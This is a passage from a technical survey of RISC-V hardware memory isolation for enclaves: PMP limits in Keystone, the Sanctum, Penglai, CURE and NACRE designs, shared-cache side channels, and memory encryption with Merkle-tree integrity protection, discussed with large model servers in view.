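When the monitor creates an enclave on one hart, entry 7 on the other harts still gives the operating system access to the enclave's memory. To remove that access, the monitor sends each of the other harts an inter-processor interrupt, which makes the hart stop its current work and run monitor code that adds the closed entry.

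The monitor needs these interrupts only when it creates or destroys an enclave. Lee and colleagues found that creation and destruction took longer on a four-core chip than on single-core ones, and attributed the difference to these interrupts. The delay would probably grow on a server with dozens of cores. It would matter little for a model server that runs for weeks, but more for a service that starts a new enclave for every request.

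### What the protection costs in normal use

Lee and colleagues ran their general benchmarks on SiFive's HiFive Unleashed, a development board with four 1 GHz cores that execute instructions in order. The host ran Linux 4.15, and the team averaged ten runs of each test. Of the four benchmark suites, Beebs, CoreMark and RV8 mainly exercise the processor and memory, and IOZone reads and writes files.

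On the first three suites, Keystone ran within 0.7% of the speed of ordinary Linux, excluding the time taken to create and destroy the enclave. In a separate breakdown, RV8's eight programs, which include encryption, compression and sorting, ran between 2.8% faster and 0.1% slower in the enclave. Isolation probably didn't cause differences this small.

This result is expected from the design, since the hardware checks each access and the monitor runs only at switches and other traps. A switch takes about 1.8 microseconds on this board. If the host interrupted an enclave a hundred times a second, the switches out and back would take less than 0.04% of a core's time, plus the time to refill the TLB. Creating an enclave took 20,000 to 30,000 cycles, or up to 30 microseconds at 1 GHz, not counting the much longer time needed to check and hash its pages.

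File access was far slower. Besides the losses on first reads and writes, throughput fell by 38% when rewriting a file, 41% when rereading it, and 55% when repeatedly rewriting the same record. Apart from the extra copy through the shared buffer, Lee and colleagues identified two causes: each request has a fixed overhead, which affects small records most, and the buffer competes with the file's data for cache space.

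These delays arise because the host cannot read or write the enclave's memory directly, not because of the PMP check. A model server could avoid most of the slowdown by loading its weights once and keeping them in memory.

These suites consist of small programs. The RV8 program that Keystone's optional paging system handled worst used a 4 MB buffer. The results are good evidence that PMP adds little overhead to ordinary computation, but the suites did not test an enclave that fills most of a server's memory.

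### Few entries, few enclaves

The specification allows a chip to have 0, 16 or 64 PMP entries, and lets the manufacturer fix some of them permanently at zero. Many chips therefore have fewer usable entries than the specification suggests. The U54 has eight. According to Keystone's *RISC-V Background*, Rocket Chip also has eight per core by default, while the QEMU emulator's standard RISC-V machine has 16.

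Keystone uses one entry for the monitor and one for the operating system, so the published version of Lee and colleagues' paper gives the limit as *N* − 2 enclaves on a chip with *N* entries, or six with eight entries and 14 with 16. An enclave occupies its entry from creation to destruction, even while idle.

Nelson and Wang gave lower figures for Keystone on the U54, with four enclaves under NAPOT and two under TOR. In their TOR layout, the monitor, the operating system and each enclave take two entries apiece.

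Other monitors need fewer entries because they arrange memory differently. Nelson and Wang describe a RISC-V version of CertiKOS, a small kernel that gives each process a fixed range of memory. CertiKOS opens one range for start-up code and one for the running process. PMP denies access to everything else by default, so four entries are enough for any number of processes. Keystone cannot do the same because its host operating system is designed to use all of memory, and excluding each enclave from that access takes at least one entry.

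The RISC-V version of Komodo puts all its enclaves in one PMP region and separates them with page tables, so the number of enclaves doesn't depend on the number of PMP entries. But the monitor has to control every enclave's page tables, which Keystone leaves to the runtime inside each enclave. While an enclave runs, Komodo's monitor sets a control bit that makes the hart trap if the enclave tries to switch to a different set of page tables.

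### A 140 GiB enclave

An enclave of 140 GiB could hold a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, with almost 10 GiB left for the program and its working data. A single NAPOT entry cannot cover it exactly, because 140 GiB is not a power of two. The next size up, 256 GiB, would take another 116 GiB from the host. Instead, the monitor can combine three NAPOT regions of 128, 8 and 4 GiB, or use a single TOR range.

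The table counts the entries, assuming that the monitor and the operating system use one NAPOT entry each.

| Layout | Monitor and operating system | 140 GiB enclave | Left on a chip with 8 | Left on a chip with 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three NAPOT regions | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| One TOR range | 2 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

With three NAPOT regions per enclave, a chip with eight entries has room for two enclaves of this size, and a chip with 16 has room for four. With separate TOR ranges, the chips have room for three and seven. This is enough for a machine that serves one or two large models.

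Protecting enclaves from vendor firmware takes more PMP entries. Dorami needs at least nine, so it cannot run on a chip with eight. On a chip with 16, it leaves seven, enough for two of these enclaves with NAPOT or three with TOR.

### Contiguous memory and fragmentation

Each PMP region must be a contiguous stretch of physical memory, so the host's driver has to find the whole stretch for a Keystone enclave before it calls the monitor. An ordinary program does not need contiguous physical memory, because its page tables can map scattered pages to consecutive virtual addresses.

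NAPOT also requires each region to start at a multiple of its size. On a server whose 256 GiB of memory starts at 2 GiB (0x80000000) and ends at 258 GiB, a 128 GiB region can only run from 128 to 256 GiB. The 8 GiB region could then run from 120 to 128 GiB, and the 4 GiB region from 116 to 120 GiB. If the operating system has already put something immovable in the 128 GiB region, this layout fails however much memory is free elsewhere.

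TOR removes the alignment rule, but the memory must still be contiguous. Suppose a 4 GiB enclave already occupies the addresses from 128 to 132 GiB on the same server. That leaves 126 GiB on either side, so a 140 GiB enclave does not fit even though 252 GiB remain in total. Splitting the new enclave into two TOR ranges would take four entries. A chip with eight entries would then have one left, after counting the small enclave's own.

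Moving the small enclave would solve the problem, but Lee and colleagues left relocation to future work. They also suggested placing enclaves next to each other to use fewer PMP entries, but the host then cannot recover a destroyed enclave's memory until all the later enclaves are destroyed too. On a machine dedicated to one model, the operator can avoid most of these difficulties by reserving a large block of memory at boot. A cloud server that constantly creates and destroys enclaves of different sizes would have more trouble.

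### Two programs in the same mode

A PMP entry's permissions apply equally to supervisor and user mode, and the entry has no field that identifies a particular program. A Keystone enclave's runtime and the host's operating system both run in supervisor mode, so any given set of PMP register values gives them the same access. PMP separates them only because the monitor rewrites the registers whenever the hart switches from one to the other.

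Every switch therefore has to go through M-mode and flush the TLB. Isolation also depends on the monitor updating the right PMP entries on the right harts every time. PMP also cannot protect an application from the runtime in its own enclave.

Sahita and colleagues describe PMP rules as typically static. Static rules suit a region that stays the same from boot, such as the firmware's own memory, better than a changing set of enclaves. The newer memory protection tables record permissions for each supervisor domain, page by page if necessary.

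### Devices and memory chips

PMP checks only accesses by harts, so a device that uses direct memory access could read an enclave's memory even if every PMP entry were correct. To prevent this, the chip needs a separate check on device accesses, such as an IOPMP or a suitably equipped IOMMU.

PMP does not encrypt memory, so it cannot stop someone with a probe on the memory bus from reading a model's decrypted weights. The RISC-V instruction set does not define memory encryption, and Sahita and colleagues leave it to each platform's maker.

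## Designs that change the hardware: Sanctum, Penglai, CURE and NACRE

PMP compares each memory access with a short list of address ranges, whichever program makes it. Four research designs add circuits to overcome some of the limits of this approach. Sanctum checks page-table entries as the processor reads them, and Penglai checks them before they are written. CURE checks each access on the bus between the cores and memory. NACRE gives the hardware an identity for each Linux container and checks memory pages against it. All four keep a security monitor in M-mode to configure the new circuits.

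### Sanctum's regions

A shared cache is divided into many sets, each holding a few lines of data. Certain bits of a physical address select the only set that can hold data from that address. The upper bits form the page number, which the operating system chooses through its page tables. The two groups of bits partly overlap. Costan and colleagues call the overlapping bits the region index, and all memory with the same index forms one region.

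Addresses in different regions never share a cache set, so if the monitor gives each region to a single owner, it separates the owners in both memory and the cache.

Costan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy computer that has 256 KB of memory, 4 KB pages and a cache of 512 sets with 64-byte lines. Bits 0 to 5 of an address select the byte within a line, bits 6 to 14 select the set, and the page number starts at bit 12. Bits 12 to 14 are therefore part of both the set index and the page number, and they divide memory into eight regions of 32 KB, each with 64 cache sets.

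Without further changes, neighbouring pages fall into different regions, and each region holds every eighth page. An operating system that owned the first four regions could not allocate a contiguous buffer larger than 16 KB, although fast devices need large buffers. Sanctum adds a small circuit, the cache address shifter, which rotates the page number to the right before the cache uses it. On the toy computer, a rotation of three bits makes each region one contiguous 32 KB block.

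The table follows the address 0x0D2A4 through the toy computer. The cache tag is the part of an address that the cache stores to identify a line.

| Address bits | Value | Role without the shifter | Role with a three-bit rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17–15 | 001 | Part of the cache tag | Region 1 |
| 14–12 | 101 | Region 5 | Part of the cache tag |
| 11–6 | 001010 | Set 10 within the region | Set 10 within the region |
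| 5–0 | 100100 | Byte 36 of the line | Byte 36 of the line |

The byte goes into set 5 × 64 + 10 = 330 without the shifter and set 1 × 64 + 10 = 74 with it. Region 1 now covers addresses 0x08000 to 0x0FFFF and sets 64 to 127. If an enclave owns region 1, no other program can place data in those sets or displace the enclave's data from them.

### Sanctum's page-table walker and DMA filter

When the TLB lacks a translation, a circuit called the page-table walker reads the page tables from memory. An ordinary core has one register that points to the current tables. Sanctum adds a second for the enclave's own tables, which sit in the enclave's memory. Two more registers hold a base and a mask that define the enclave's range of virtual addresses. The core applies the mask to the address being translated and compares the result with the base. If they match, the walker uses the enclave's tables.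 Otherwise it uses the operating system's tables, through which the enclave can reach its host application's memory.

Sanctum leaves the page-table walker unchanged and adds a filter on the data it receives. For each set of page tables, the monitor writes a bitmap with one bit per region. The filter extracts the region index from every entry that the walker fetches and looks up the matching bit. If the bit is 0, the filter marks the entry as invalid, and the core raises a page fault.

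Suppose the enclave on the toy computer owns region 1 and the operating system owns the other seven. The operating system's bitmap is then 11111101, with region 0 on the right. A hostile operating system can still write a page-table entry that points to the page at 0x0D000, but the walker receives that entry as invalid, so the operating system never gets a usable translation.

The filter acts only when the walker reads an entry, so it would miss a translation already in the TLB. To guard against this, the monitor keeps a counter that it advances whenever an owner gives up a region. It records the counter's value for that region and at each core's latest TLB flush. It releases the region only after every core that might hold an old translation has flushed its TLB since the owner gave up the region.

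Devices do not use these page tables, so Sanctum puts a separate filter in the memory controller. The monitor sets one range of memory that devices may use, and the controller drops any transfer that starts or ends outside it. If the range is region 0 of the toy computer, a transfer from 0x07F00 to 0x08100 fails because its end lies in region 1. The filter protects enclaves from hostile devices, but it does not let an enclave work privately with an accelerator.

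### What Sanctum costs

Costan and colleagues estimated that the page-table changes and the shifter add 1,450 logic gates and 700 flip-flops (one-bit storage cells) to each core. The DMA filter adds another 600 gates and 128 flip-flops for the whole chip. Their headline figure of 500 gates per core, or 0.78% of a Rocket core, does not match this breakdown. At the same ratio, 1,450 gates would be about 2.3% of a core, which is still small. The new circuits do not lower the core's clock speed.

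The evaluation used standard integer benchmarks on a simulated four-core machine with 4 GB of memory in 64 regions and an 8 MB shared cache. It compared each program's run time with that of the same program on an ordinary machine, where it had the whole cache to itself. With a quarter of the cache, most memory-heavy programs slowed by less than 3%. The largest slowdown was 23%, for the program mcf with an eighth of the cache. The extra check on page-table entries added less than 0.01%, so nearly all the slowdown comes from the smaller cache.

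An awkward side effect of the scheme is that an enclave's share of the cache equals its share of the memory. On a 256 GiB server with 64 regions, each region would be 4 GiB, so the 140 GiB enclave from the previous section would need 35 regions and would get 35/64 of the cache. It could use any free regions, adjacent or not. But even an enclave of a few megabytes would occupy a whole 4 GiB region. The operating system and the monitor's records need at least one region each, which leaves room for at most 62 enclaves.

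Bahmani and colleagues object that this method changes how the operating system lays out all its memory and that the system cannot efficiently adjust the division while running. This would hardly matter on a server dedicated to one model, because the operator could fix the division at boot.

### Penglai's guarded page tables

A cloud service may run thousands of small programs at once, so it needs smaller units of memory than Sanctum's regions. Feng and colleagues designed Penglai to assign single pages. The operating system still chooses which pages each program gets, but Penglai's guarded page tables are in memory that only the monitor can write, so the operating system has to call the monitor to record its choices.

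A request to map a page works as follows:

1. The operating system chooses a physical page and passes the proposed page-table entry to the monitor.
2. The monitor looks up the page's owner. If the page belongs to an enclave, the monitor refuses to map it for the operating system or for another enclave.
3. If the owner is right, the monitor writes the entry into the guarded area.
4. The processor later uses the entry for address translation in the normal way, but only from tables inside the guarded area. An operating system therefore gains nothing by building a false table elsewhere.

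When a page changes hands, the monitor also has to remove the previous owner's mapping and clear the old translation from the TLB. The monitor does not need a contiguous block or a free PMP entry, so fragmentation does not prevent it from creating an enclave.

The check adds overhead when the tables change, because the program's ordinary reads and writes do not call the monitor. A model server that loads its weights once and keeps them in memory would make most of its calls at start-up, while a program that constantly requests and returns memory would call the monitor far more often.

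A cloud service needs enclaves that start quickly as well as small page units. At the hashing speed that Lee and colleagues measured for Keystone, hashing a 10 MB program would take about five seconds on a 1 GHz chip. Penglai avoids repeating such work by preparing a template, called a shadow enclave, and creating new enclaves from it, much as a Unix program duplicates itself with `fork`. Many copies of the same program can then start without each repeating the full preparation of secure memory. Feng and colleagues maintain that this does not weaken the security guarantees.

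"Scalable Memory Protection in the Penglai Enclave" reports that its prototype ran thousands of enclaves at the same time and supported up to 512 GB of secure memory.

Penglai's enclaves keep no state between runs, according to Wilde and colleagues. A later system, Dep-TEE, extends the design to more complex workloads that keep state. A long-running model server would benefit from Penglai's page-by-page memory but have little use for its shadow enclave.

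Guarded page tables can be implemented purely in software, and Penglai's *Getting started* lists a version that does this. Standard RISC-V has suitable features. PMP can make the guarded area read-only for the operating system, and the control bit that Komodo's monitor uses makes the hart trap when software tries to switch page tables. Penglai also offers a lighter version based on PMP and sPMP, a supervisor-mode counterpart of PMP that Penglai's developers proposed.

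### CURE's identifiers on the bus

Sanctum and Penglai both control page tables. CURE, by Bahmani and colleagues, instead lets an enclave's own kernel control its page tables freely and checks the resulting physical addresses outside the core.

CURE adds a register to each core that holds the identifier of whatever the core is running. The monitor updates the register at every switch. The core attaches the identifier to each memory request it sends over the system bus, including those from its page-table walker. The arbiter, an existing circuit in front of the memory, decides which request goes next. CURE extends it with a list of the memory regions that belong to each identifier.

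The prototype uses four-bit identifiers, which gives 16 values. Number 0 stands for the operating system, 14 for the firmware and 15 for the monitor, and the other 13 are free for enclaves. The arbiter applies a different rule to each:

- An enclave may access only its own region.
- The operating system may access everything except the regions on the list.
- The firmware may access its own region and the operating system's memory.
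- The monitor may access everything.

If a request breaks its rule, the arbiter interrupts the monitor and redirects the request to an unused area filled with zeros, so an intruder who tries to read an enclave's memory receives zeros.

A hostile enclave could leave altered data in a core's private cache and wait for the core to switch to the monitor. If the core then wrote the data back to memory, the request would carry the monitor's identifier, and the arbiter would allow it. CURE prevents this by emptying the private cache before it changes the identifier.

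### Three types of enclave

Because the identifier does not depend on the privilege mode, CURE can draw the boundary of an enclave in several places.

A **user-space enclave** is an ordinary process. The operating system schedules it and handles its system calls, and the monitor checks each switch. Its page tables sit in its own memory, and the monitor verifies every new entry. The operating system loads all its code and data pages in advance so that page faults do not reveal which pages the program uses. The enclave can register code that runs after each interrupt and looks for suspicious patterns. It cannot contain device drivers, so any data it exchanges with a device passes through the untrusted operating system and needs encryption.

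A **kernel-space enclave** contains a kernel, with or without applications, and can span several cores. The prototype uses Linux 4.19 as the enclave's kernel. Before the enclave starts, the host's Linux moves its programs off the chosen cores and gives the cores up. The enclave can include its own drivers and get exclusive use of a device. Of the three types, only this one would suit a model server that sends its computation to an accelerator.

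A **sub-space enclave** contains only part of the software in one privilege mode. CURE uses it to separate the monitor from the firmware in M-mode, a problem that Dorami and Miralis later tackled without new circuits. The hardware allows changes to the identifier register and the trap handler address only while the core is running the monitor, so a bug in the firmware does not expose the enclaves. The separation removes 3,286 lines of firmware from the trusted code and leaves a monitor of about 3,100 lines, most of them cryptography.

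### What CURE costs

On a programmable chip with two Rocket cores and no shared cache, the memory check increased the number of lookup tables by 8.6% and the number of registers by 3.8%. Carrying the identifier over the bus added 0.4% to each. The memory check sits at a single point, so its size does not grow with the number of cores, and the percentage increase should be much smaller on a large server chip. The check's size would grow with the number of enclaves. The prototype's 32-bit registers cover only 4 GiB of addresses, far too few for the weights of a large model.

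The arbiter performs its check while it decides the order of requests, so the check adds no delay. Even so, the RV8 and CoreMark suites ran on average 15.33% slower in CURE's kernel-space enclaves and 19.70% slower in its user-space enclaves. Keystone's slowdown on the same suites is much smaller, but that figure excludes set-up time, which adds to CURE's slowdown.

The three programs with the largest slowdowns made between 24,600 and 48,900 system calls in one run, mainly to request memory. Each such call from a user-space enclave goes through the monitor, which must verify the new page-table entries, so software appears to cause most of the slowdown. In a separate test on one and two cores, kernel-space enclaves were only 0.9% slower than ordinary processes.

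Enclaves are slow to start. A small process started in 0.7 milliseconds, while a user-space enclave took 24 milliseconds and a kernel-space enclave took 414. The last figure includes verifying a 3 MB kernel, freeing a core and booting the kernel on it. These delays are no obstacle for a long-running model server, although verifying a much larger program would take longer.

### NACRE's container identities

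Many cloud programs run in containers, which are groups of Linux processes with their own view of files and other resources. Containers share the host's kernel, so they start quickly and use little memory, but the host can read everything in them. The usual remedy is to put the container inside a confidential VM with its own kernel. *NACRE* (Song, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) proposes protecting the container directly and leaving its scheduling and memory allocation to the host's Linux.

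NACRE puts a small trusted program, the agent, between the container and the host's kernel. Both the agent and the kernel run in supervisor mode, because calling M-mode for every system call would be slow. PMP cannot distinguish between them, so NACRE adds a status register that records which container is running and whether the hart is executing the agent or Linux on the container's behalf.

A system call from a protected container takes this path:

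1. The status register holds a container's identity, so the hart jumps to the agent instead of to Linux.
2. The agent saves the container's registers in private memory and gives Linux a copy to work with.
3. A new instruction, `acall`, changes the status to Linux and jumps to the normal Linux handler.
4. When Linux has finished, a second new instruction, `aret`, returns to the agent, which prepares the registers and resumes the container.

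The hart does not change page tables or flush its TLB on this path. Linux has to call the monitor to copy bytes out of the container's private memory, for example to write them to a file. Any secret copied out this way still needs encryption.

A table that only the monitor can write marks each physical page as ordinary, private, a top-level page table, or in the middle of a copy. The hardware checks this table before adding a translation to the TLB, so Linux cannot read a private page even through a second mapping of its own. When a container process forks, Linux supplies new pages, and the monitor blocks all other access to each page until it has copied the data and installed the new mapping.

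### What the emulator can measure

Song and colleagues compared NACRE with ordinary containers on QEMU, a program that imitates a RISC-V machine on another computer. In five tests of system calls and pipes (channels between processes), NACRE's average over three runs was within 3.5% of the container baseline. They also ran nginx, a web server, with eight file sizes from 4 KB to 512 KB. Its average throughput was 1.9% lower under NACRE than in an ordinary container, and none of the 48 runs had a failed request.

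NACRE was slightly faster than the baseline in four of the five system-call and pipe tests, including the one with the 3.5% difference. Extra protection work should not speed a program up, so these differences are probably noise. The team left out several tests because of missing values or large outliers. In a single run, a test that created 2,000 workers took 4.6 times as long as the baseline from start to finish. Most of the extra time came before the benchmark's own timer started, so it may have been spent creating and registering the processes.

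These results do not show how fast NACRE would run on a chip, because QEMU reproduces what each instruction does but does not model the timing of a processor's pipeline, caches and TLB. On a chip, looking up a page's role might require another memory read after a TLB miss, and the designers would have to decide where to store the results of recent lookups. In QEMU, the time a lookup takes depends on the emulator's code and the computer running it.

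The emulator was also slower than real hardware. Its simplest system call took about 5 microseconds, nearly three times as long as a complete Keystone enclave switch on a 1 GHz chip, so a delay that mattered on real hardware could go unnoticed. An emulator also can't show how much chip area a design adds, because there is no circuit to measure.

The prototype also does not yet protect a container from a hostile Linux kernel, because it relies on Linux to call the monitor when switching to a protected process, and a malicious kernel could skip that call. It does not isolate protected containers from one another, and it has no attestation. Song and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and claim only that the paths they tested are feasible.

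### Gains over PMP, and why chips do not include them

The table compares the four designs with Keystone's use of PMP. The limits are those of the published prototypes and simulations.

| Design | Where the check happens | Unit of memory | Enclaves at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keystone with PMP | In each hart, against address ranges | One contiguous range per enclave | 6 with eight entries, 14 with sixteen |
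| Sanctum | As the page-table walker reads an entry | A region, 64 MB in the simulated machine | Up to 62 with 64 regions |
| Penglai | In the monitor, before it writes an entry | A single page | Thousands |
| CURE | At the memory arbiter | One contiguous region per enclave | 13 |
| NACRE | Before a translation enters the TLB | A single page | One protected container |

Penglai helps cloud services most, because it removes the low limit on the number of enclaves and the need for contiguous memory. CURE supports barely more enclaves than PMP, but it also covers firmware and devices. Because all cores share CURE's arbiter, its monitor can protect a new region by changing one setting, while Keystone's monitor has to interrupt every other hart.

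None of the four became a standard part of RISC-V chips, probably largely because they depend on particular hardware. Sanctum's regions depend on how a cache selects its sets, which the instruction set leaves to each chip's designer. CURE needs a bus that carries identifiers. Some common buses have spare signals for this, but Bahmani and colleagues had to extend Rocket Chip's. A chip maker would have to modify and retest these parts before any software used them, whereas PMP was already in the specification and on boards that people could buy.

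The research software also became less dependent on the new circuits. The monitor in *Sanctorum* does not need Sanctum's own hardware, and Penglai has a software-only version. CURE's prototype had no hypervisor support because that part of RISC-V was still unfinished in 2020. Cloud customers who wanted to protect whole virtual machines needed a different design. RISC-V International is now developing memory protection tables, which give chip makers a common format for the kind of page-by-page control that Penglai and NACRE built separately.

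## Shared caches and attacks on the memory chips

PMP, Penglai's guarded page tables and CURE's bus check all control which addresses a program can access. An attacker can get around these checks by timing accesses to its own memory or by attaching a probe to the memory chips.

### How a shared cache leaks addresses

A very small cache might have four sets, each with room for two 64-byte lines. Designers call these places ways. The cache finds the set for an address by dividing the address by 64, rounding down, and taking the remainder after dividing the result by four.

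A victim program keeps a four-line table at address 0x1000 and uses a secret number from 0 to 3 to choose which line to read. An attacker on another core owns 512 bytes at 0x8000, exactly enough to fill the cache. The attack takes three steps:

1. The attacker reads all its own data, which fills every set.
2. The victim reads one line of its table, and the cache discards one of the attacker's lines to make room.
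3. The attacker reads its data again and times each read.

| Set | Victim's table line | Attacker's lines | Attacker's second read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0x1000 | 0x8000, 0x8100 | Both fast |
| 1 | 0x1040 | 0x8040, 0x8140 | Both fast |
| 2 | 0x1080 | 0x8080, 0x8180 | At least one slow |
| 3 | 0x10C0 | 0x80C0, 0x81C0 | Both fast |

From the slow read in set 2, the attacker learns that the secret number is 2. Real caches are larger and noisier, so an attacker has to repeat the measurement many times. Some AES software reads tables in this way, at positions that depend on the encryption key.

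Most of a model server's work leaks less than this, because a typical model reads the same weights in the same order whatever the user types. But the server also looks up each word of the prompt in a table, and some models use different blocks of weights for different inputs. Those accesses depend on the user's text, so a shared cache might leak something about the prompts as well as the key.

### Dividing the cache by ways

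In the small cache, the hardware could reserve one way of every set for the victim and the other for the attacker. The attacker could then fill only four lines, and the victim's read would never displace them. When the attacker read those lines again, every read would be fast whatever the secret number was, but each program would have only half the cache.

Sanctum divides the cache by sets, which restricts where each program's data can sit in memory. Dividing it by ways avoids this restriction, because ways do not depend on addresses. However, there can be no more partitions than ways, and server caches often have only about 16.

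Keystone offers this defence as an optional plugin of about 300 lines in the monitor. The plugin uses a control built into the 2 MB shared cache of SiFive's FU540, the chip on the HiFive Unleashed board. When a hart enters an enclave, the monitor reserves and flushes some of the cache's ways. Other cores cannot place lines in those ways while the enclave runs, and PMP stops them from reading the enclave's lines directly. The host can use the ways again whenever the enclave pauses or stops.

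Lee and colleagues gave an enclave 8 of the cache's 16 ways and ran the RV8 programs. Five of the eight stayed within 2% of their speed on ordinary Linux, so the flushes themselves added little time. The other three, which use more data, slowed by 41% (primes), 66% (aes) and 128% (miniz, a compression program). Sanctum's simulated slowdowns were much smaller, but its tests used different programs with at least as much cache. A large model's weights do not fit in any processor cache, so having a smaller share of the cache might slow a model server less than it slowed miniz.

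CURE also divides the shared cache by ways. Its requests already carry the ID of the enclave that made them, so the cache can allocate ways to each enclave separately.

Penglai locks individual cache lines instead. Other programs' accesses cannot displace a locked line, so the victim's reads of that line no longer change what an attacker can measure. This suits small secrets such as an expanded AES-128 key, which takes 176 bytes, or three lines if aligned. A common set of AES lookup tables takes 4 KB, or 64 lines. Locking takes little cache space from other programs, but the enclave's developer has to know which data needs it.

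Software can also avoid the leak by never using a secret to choose a memory address. RISC-V's optional cryptography instructions compute AES without lookup tables, and using them is probably the simplest way to protect the key that decrypts a model's weights.

### Clearing a core between programs

Programs that take turns on one core also share its private caches, its TLB and its branch predictor, a circuit that guesses which way the program will go next. Dividing the shared cache does not prevent leaks through these parts, so Sanctum, Keystone and CURE flush private caches when they switch programs. ACE assumes that a switch clears any traces the previous program left.

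A monitor can clear only the state that the chip lets it clear. Early in 2025, a security committee at RISC-V International recorded in its minutes that a "temporal fence" had become an accepted requirement, although it would be difficult to test and certify. Such a fence would stop one program's activity from affecting the timing of the next. In January 2026 the organisation called for candidates to lead a task group on timing fences, according to its running log of technical work, the *RISC-V Tech Journal*.

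Speculative execution needs a further defence, because it can leave traces while the victim is still running. In December 2025, members were debating a speculation barrier, an instruction that would stop a processor from running ahead. RISC-V still had no dedicated barrier in August 2026.

None of these measures hides how long a whole computation takes. Lee and colleagues treat timing attacks on the enclave's application as out of scope and expect the application's developer to deal with them. Without its plugin, Keystone does not defend against attacks on the shared cache. Intel's threat model for SGX also excludes cache attacks.

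RISC-V also has a standard interface for allocating cache capacity and memory bandwidth, intended mainly to stop one workload from slowing another. Sahita and colleagues describe extensions that let machine-mode software control these allocations and keep one isolated workload from reading another's usage counters. An allocation may also block the attack in the example, depending on how strictly the chip's cache enforces it.

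### Reading, changing and replaying memory

An attacker can sometimes read protected memory without a probe by altering a memory module. The module reports its size when the machine starts, and if it reports too large a size, two physical addresses can lead to the same memory cell. PMP might block one address and allow the other. *PRISM* (2026) cites a paper showing that this trick, called aliasing, works in practice against PMP.

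**Encryption** protects against an attacker who reads the memory chips. The memory controller encrypts each line as it leaves the processor chip and decrypts it on return. In counter mode, the controller combines a secret key, the line's address and a counter to produce a string of bits, then XORs it with the data. The counter goes up at every write, so the same data encrypts differently each time. The controller can compute the string while it waits for the data, which hides much of the decryption delay.

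Encryption alone does not stop an attacker from changing the data. If a memory line is encrypted in counter mode, an attacker who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data, without needing to know the data.

To detect changes, the controller computes a short code called an **integrity tag** from the secret key, the address, the counter and the encrypted line, and stores the tag with the line. An attacker without the key cannot compute a valid tag for altered data or for a line moved to another address.

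In a **replay** attack, the attacker copies a line together with its counter and tag, waits until the program has changed the line, and then puts the old copy back. The check still passes because the old tag matches the old data. An attacker could use this to restore an earlier setting or a password that is no longer valid. To detect replay, the processor needs some record of the current state where the attacker cannot reach it.

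| Protection | Reading | Changing | Replaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Encryption | Blocked | Possible | Possible |
| Encryption and tags | Blocked | Detected | Possible |
| Encryption, tags and a tree with its root on the chip | Blocked | Detected | Detected |

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree reduces that record to a single hash. Suppose memory holds four lines, A to D. The processor hashes each line, then hashes the results for A and B together and those for C and D together. It hashes these two values together to get the root, which it keeps on the chip. The other hashes can stay in ordinary memory.

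To check line C, the processor hashes it, fetches the hash of D and the joint hash of A and B, and recomputes the root. If an attacker has put back an old copy of C, the result differs from the root on the chip. Restoring the old hashes as well does not help, because the attacker cannot change the root. Each time the program writes to C, the processor updates the hashes above it and the root.

The tree grows with the memory it protects. If each hash takes eight bytes and the processor combines eight at a time, a tree for 512 GiB of memory needs 11 levels. In the worst case, one read from memory requires 11 more. Processors reduce these extra reads by keeping recently checked hashes on the chip and stopping at the first one they find. The hashes also take up about a seventh as much space as the data, or 20 GiB for the 140 GiB enclave discussed earlier.

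A Bonsai Merkle tree is smaller than a tree over all of memory because it covers only the counters. Each line's tag already depends on its counter, so an old line fails the check if the counter is current. *Extending RISC-V Keystone To Include Efficient Secure Memory* (2024), a presentation at the RISC-V architecture workshop CARRV, proposed adding such a tree and counter-mode encryption to Keystone, on the grounds that isolation is not enough.

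### Penglai's mountable tree

SGX's first version used one tree over its 128 MB of protected memory. Penglai's Mountable Merkle Tree instead uses a root tree and many subtrees, each covering part of memory. When a program starts using a part, the hardware mounts its subtree by checking the subtree's root against the root tree and then keeping that root on the chip. Later checks in that part of memory can stop at the stored root.

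If each subtree covered 128 MiB, for example, the 11 levels would split into seven within a subtree and four in the root tree, so a read from a mounted subtree would climb at most seven levels. The 140 GiB enclave would use 1,120 subtrees. At eight bytes each, their roots would take only about 9 KB on the chip.

The 512 GB limit that Feng and colleagues reported is about 4,000 times SGX's. However, *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a competing design for servers, traced Penglai's slowdown to the extra memory reads needed to check the integrity tree. It concluded that counter-mode encryption with such a tree scales poorly as protected memory grows.

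A model server might slow down less than most programs, because it reads its weights largely in order and, in the simple tree above, each group of eight hashes covers eight neighbouring lines. As a rough estimate, reading the hashes would add about a seventh, or 14%, to its memory traffic, far below the worst case of 11 extra reads for every read. Programs that jump around in memory would do much worse.

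### Running from on-chip memory

Keystone can resist a memory probe without any encryption hardware if the enclave is small. On the FU540, the monitor can convert up to 2 MB of the shared cache into ordinary on-chip memory. The host first loads the enclave into main memory, with page tables that already point to the on-chip addresses. The monitor then copies the enclave onto the chip, measures it there and runs it. The plugin that does this adds about 50 lines of code to the monitor.

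A larger enclave has to move pages in and out. When it needs a page that is not on the chip, the runtime encrypts a randomly chosen on-chip page with AES in software and copies it to ordinary memory. Lee and colleagues tested this with 1 MB of on-chip memory. The table shows how much longer six of the RV8 programs took in this setup than on ordinary Linux.

| Program | Page faults | Extra time, without encryption | Extra time, with encryption |
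|---|---|---|---|
| sha512 | 0 | None | None |
| bigint | 168 | 0.4% | 12% |
| miniz | 18,341 | 80% | 616% |
| aes | 59,716 | 1,471% | 4,553% |
| qsort | 285,147 | 12,446% | 26,832% |
| primes | 66 million | 65,476% | Did not finish in about 10 hours |

Programs that fit on the chip did not slow down. The primes program reads a 4 MB buffer in random order, so almost every access moved a page. The prototype had only partial integrity protection, so these figures reflect the overhead of stopping someone from reading memory. Full protection against changes and replay would add to that overhead. The monitor would also have to run from on-chip memory, which Lee and colleagues proposed but did not build.

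The 140 GiB enclave is about 70,000 times larger than the 2 MB of on-chip memory available. A small enclave that manages the decryption key could fit there, but the weights would still be unencrypted in ordinary memory while the model ran.

### What the RISC-V specifications leave open

The RISC-V instruction set leaves memory encryption to each platform's maker. Sahita and colleagues say that the encryption method may use the identifier of a supervisor domain, an isolated group of software with its own memory. Ortiz, in *RISC V Confidential Computing*, describes hardware that selects the encryption key from the physical address and the domain's identifier. A single key for all of memory is enough to defeat a simple probe. With separate keys, a domain that reached another's memory through a fault or an alias would get only scrambled data.

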